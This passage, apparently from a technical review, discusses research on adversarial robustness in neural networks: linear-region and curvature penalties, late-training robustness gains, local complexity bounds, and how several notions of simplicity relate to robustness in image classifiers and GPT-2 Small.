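The penalty made the networks much more robust and much easier to verify than ordinary training did. Without the penalty, a solver took almost 2,000 minutes to check 1,000 images on one set of MNIST networks and certified only 1% of them. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%. Verification is easier with the penalty because fewer units switch on or off near each image.

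Adversarial training alone did about as well against attacks on MNIST. This suggests but doesn't prove that a network can have large input margins while many of its units still switch on or off near the data points.

The penalty enlarges both distances, so these results don't separate the effect of the regions from that of the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues came closer to separating them by training more networks with only the boundary term and comparing these with networks trained with both terms that had similar test error. Each range below contains the average ℓ2 input margin of 1,000 test images.

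| Dataset | Hidden layers | Both terms | Boundary term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that the region term raises the lower bounds, while the upper bounds favour neither version. For traffic signs, the ranges don't overlap, so the networks trained with the region term certainly had larger average input margins. On the other datasets, the larger regions may only have made the margins easier to prove. The comparison has no networks trained with the region term alone, so it doesn't show whether larger regions by themselves would move the boundary away from the data points.

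### Training for lower curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks for a few more epochs on images altered with DeepFool. The curvature of the loss, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In slices through the input space, the decision boundaries also became flatter and moved farther from the images.

A comparison of attacks supports the curvature measurements. Before the extra training, a single gradient step of size 4/255 left 38.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the same limit, left only 0.2% after 20 steps. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step was almost as effective as 20, as we would expect if the gradient changes little within that limit.

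To explain why low curvature might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let g be its gradient, ν its largest curvature in any direction, and c the increase in loss needed to change the prediction. A change of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

r ≥ (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, the lower bound falls from 1 without curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. Moving along the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound, which equals the lower bound when the gradient points in that direction. The average alignment between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, where 1 means that they coincide. At ν = 4, these alignments give upper bounds of 0.61 and 0.52, close to the lower bound of 0.5.

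These bounds apply to the quadratic approximation, which can be poor for confident predictions because the loss is nearly flat there. For 3x + 4y − 5 at (3, 1), the approximation puts the boundary about 12.7 away, but the true distance is 1.6. The bounds also depend on the gradient, so lower curvature implies a larger distance only if the gradient does not grow.

The main experiment lowered curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ordinary networks for 20 more epochs with the added penalty

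‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z follows the signs of the gradient. They call the method CURE. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
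| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on attacked images. Stronger attacks barely changed the result. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20, and 44.5% under an attack that needs no gradients. During the extra training, curvature fell steadily while accuracy under attack rose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a cause of the robustness from adversarial training rather than a by-product.

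The experiment supports a causal role for the penalty, but the penalty depends on distance to the boundary as well as curvature. The step hz leads towards the boundary, where the gradient of the loss is larger even if the logits are linear. For a linear classifier whose logit difference has slope 5, and a step of length 1.5 in the direction of the gradient, the penalty is about 3.6 at an input margin of 1.6 and about 0.000001 at an input margin of 3.2. CURE thus rewards large input margins directly, even when the curvature of the logits does not change. A clearer test would penalise changes in the gradient of the logits while holding the size of that gradient fixed.

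*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) suggests penalising an upper bound on curvature over the whole input space. Such a bound can guarantee a minimum input margin instead of approximating the margin. If the logit difference is 8, its gradient norm is 5 and the gradient nowhere changes by more than 6 per unit of distance, the input margin is at least 1, because moving a distance of 1 can lower the logit difference by at most 5 + 6/2 = 8. This requires smooth activation functions, since the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear regions.

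### Regions late in training

Humayun and colleagues tracked linear regions during very long training runs. Their work extends the study of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. They also measured accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images and found that it could rise long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to improve on perturbed images after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on them almost matched its ordinary accuracy.

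The number of units that switch near the images usually dropped at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then dropped again. The second drop always began before the late improvement in robustness or test accuracy.

Humayun and colleagues computed the exact linear regions on a plane through three MNIST training images to see where the borders between regions had moved. Late in training, the borders had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. The number of borders also fell around randomly chosen points, so they had not spread out over the rest of the input space. Networks with GeLU units, which are smooth, showed a similar pattern, as did a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text.

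Wider and deeper networks reached the last phase sooner, and fitting more randomly labelled images delayed it. Batch normalisation largely removed the effect. With batch normalisation, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a higher count near the images, the count fell less late in training, and robustness did not improve. Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalisation places the borders as close to the training data as possible.

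This exception makes a link between regions and robustness more plausible, but batch normalisation also changes many other things about training. The experiments also measured robustness with PGD rather than input margins. PGD can fail when logits are very large, and most of these networks trained for a long time without weight decay to limit their weights, so part of the measured improvement may come from the attack failing. This is less of a concern for MNIST, because those networks did use weight decay and Lyu and Li had also found, using a minimum-norm attack, that robustness rose late in training.

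Humayun and colleagues say they can't explain why the borders move so late. A piecewise linear approximation needs the most pieces where the function bends most, which in classification is near the decision boundary, but this doesn't explain the timing. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks trained with Adam.

### The bound on local complexity

Patel and Montúfar developed their theory partly to explain these results. Their measure of local complexity is the density of borders between linear regions near a data point. They define this density by adding Gaussian noise to the units' biases and dividing the expected area of the borders inside a tiny ball around the point by the ball's volume. For a one-dimensional input, this is the expected number of bends per unit of distance.

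They show that each unit u contributes approximately

‖∇zᵤ(x)‖ · ρᵤ(zᵤ(x)),

averaged over the noise, provided that the unit can affect the output. Here zᵤ is the unit's input without its constant term, and ρᵤ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the unit switches. In the function with a bend at x = 1, suppose that zᵤ is x and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The unit then contributes 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.80 at x = 1.

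The result depends on how the weights represent the function. Multiplying the unit's incoming weight and constant term by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the function unchanged, but with the same noise, the contribution becomes practically zero at x = 0 and 8.0 at x = 1. Normalised output margins have a similar weakness.

The theorem that connects local complexity to slopes has the form

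total variation ≤ C/(cL) · (local complexity + correction terms),

where total variation is the average gradient norm of the output over the data, L is the number of layers, and c depends on the noise. C is the largest Lipschitz constant of any part of the network that runs from a hidden layer to the output. If local complexity halves while C doubles, the bound stays the same apart from the corrections.

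A bound on total variation can also guarantee an input margin, but only for networks with a single number as input. Suppose the output is above γ at a point, and the data density is at least q everywhere within distance ε. If total variation is at most qγ, the prediction cannot change within that distance, because the output would have to fall by more than the average slope allows. The argument depends on the output margin as well as the slope, and it doesn't apply to images, where the network can be steep in places that contain almost no data.

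Patel and Montúfar also trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell together while accuracy under adversarial attack rose. They caution that their theorem may not fully explain how local complexity and total variation are related during training, because the Lipschitz constants also change and the behaviour can be more complicated. They also leave open why training lowers local complexity.

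### Other meanings of simplicity

Two recent studies found that robustness and simplicity do not always go together when "simple" means something other than few bends or low curvature. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, call a model simpler if it responds more to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail. They gradually blend the coarse part of one image into another image and add up the changes in a logit, relative to the size of the change in the image. They then do the same with the fine detail, and consider a model simpler when the ratio of the coarse result to the fine one is higher.

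They studied CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, after further training on CIFAR-10. They simplified the ResNets by replacing the ReLUs with smoother units, and the image transformer ViT-B/16 by reducing the scale of its normalisation layers. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03 for the least and most simplified versions that they attacked. Pixle is an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients.

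| Model | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Unaltered | PGD | PGD-like attack with momentum | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 12.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% | 20.9% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 90.6% |

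The simpler versions were slightly more accurate on unaltered images but less robust to the gradient-based attacks. The trend was not perfectly steady across the intermediate versions, some of which did best against Pixle. Chang and colleagues conclude that more complex models are more robust to most gradient-based attacks.

Their attacks were probably too weak to reveal much about input margins. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested had 0.0% accuracy under changes of about the same size, while the least simplified ResNet-50 kept 41.2% accuracy without adversarial training. On that ResNet-50, a one-step attack left 53.9% of the images correctly classified, but a multi-step version left 88.3%, although more steps should normally make the attack stronger. Smoother units may simply have given the attacks more useful gradients.

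Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compares three kinds of simplicity in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies of the model further on a billion tokens of text, one of them with small adversarial changes to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. An attack then raised the loss by 0.36 in the adversarially trained model and by 1.64 in the other. Both models still completed sentences with the correct one of two names in more than 99% of the test prompts.

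The robust model was simpler by two of the measures. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.7% less error. The robust model also had fewer of these features active at the relevant positions in the name task (1,196, compared with 1,612 in the standard model).

The third measure was circuit size, the number of the model's 32,491 internal connections needed to reproduce its behaviour on the task. Elimadi kept the most important connections and replaced the signals in the rest with signals from a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference for the correct name that the circuit recovers.

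| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needed fewer connections than the robust model at 70% faithfulness, but eight times as many at 95%. Elimadi counts a set of connections as a circuit only at 85% faithfulness or above, because smaller sets don't reproduce the behaviour well enough. Robust models also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95% with other strengths of adversarial training and with a different collection of text. Adversarial training made the computation simpler by some measures, but whether it made the circuit smaller depended on how closely the circuit had to match the model. The experiment measured robustness by the rise in loss under attack and simplicity for a whole task, so it didn't test whether individual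 prompts with larger margins have simpler computations.
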